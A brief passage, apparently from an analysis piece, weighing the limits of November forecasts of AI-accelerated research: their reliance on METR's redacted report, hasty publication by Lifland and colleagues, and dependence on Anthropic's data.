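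The biggest weakness of the November forecasts is that they depend on METR's heavily redacted report, whose conclusions the forecasters can't check. Lifland and colleagues also published within five days and warned that their modelling might contain errors. The underlying data came from Anthropic, so these forecasts are not a fully independent test of Anthropic's date. Similar access to OpenAI or Google would show whether AI is speeding up research this much anywhere else.
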